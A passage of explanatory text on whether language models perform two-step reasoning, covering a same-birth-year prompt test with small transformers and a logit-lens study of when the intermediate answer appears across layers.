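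Two-step questions can also be tested with all the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. For example, a prompt might give the birth years of Ann, Ben and Cal, say that Dee was born in the same year as Ben, and ask when Dee was born. The names carry no useful associations, so the model has to find Ben and then look up Ben's year. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Other wordings and answer formats did not change the result.

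These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result does not show that transformers in general cannot do this. Even the 50% is weak evidence that the largest models found the middle person, because a network would score the same by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two.

A model that has learned both facts can still fail a two-step question if the middle answer becomes available too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a trained model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states at earlier layers. By layer 5, the hidden state at the word for the first relation strongly favoured the middle answer. In later layers, the hidden state at the word for the second relation began to favour the final answer. A two-step method would produce this order, because the second step needs the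 result of the first. But the logit lens only reads hidden states, so the evidence is correlational. To show that the later layers use the middle answer, a researcher would have to replace it at layer 5, as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas, and check that the final answer changes to match.
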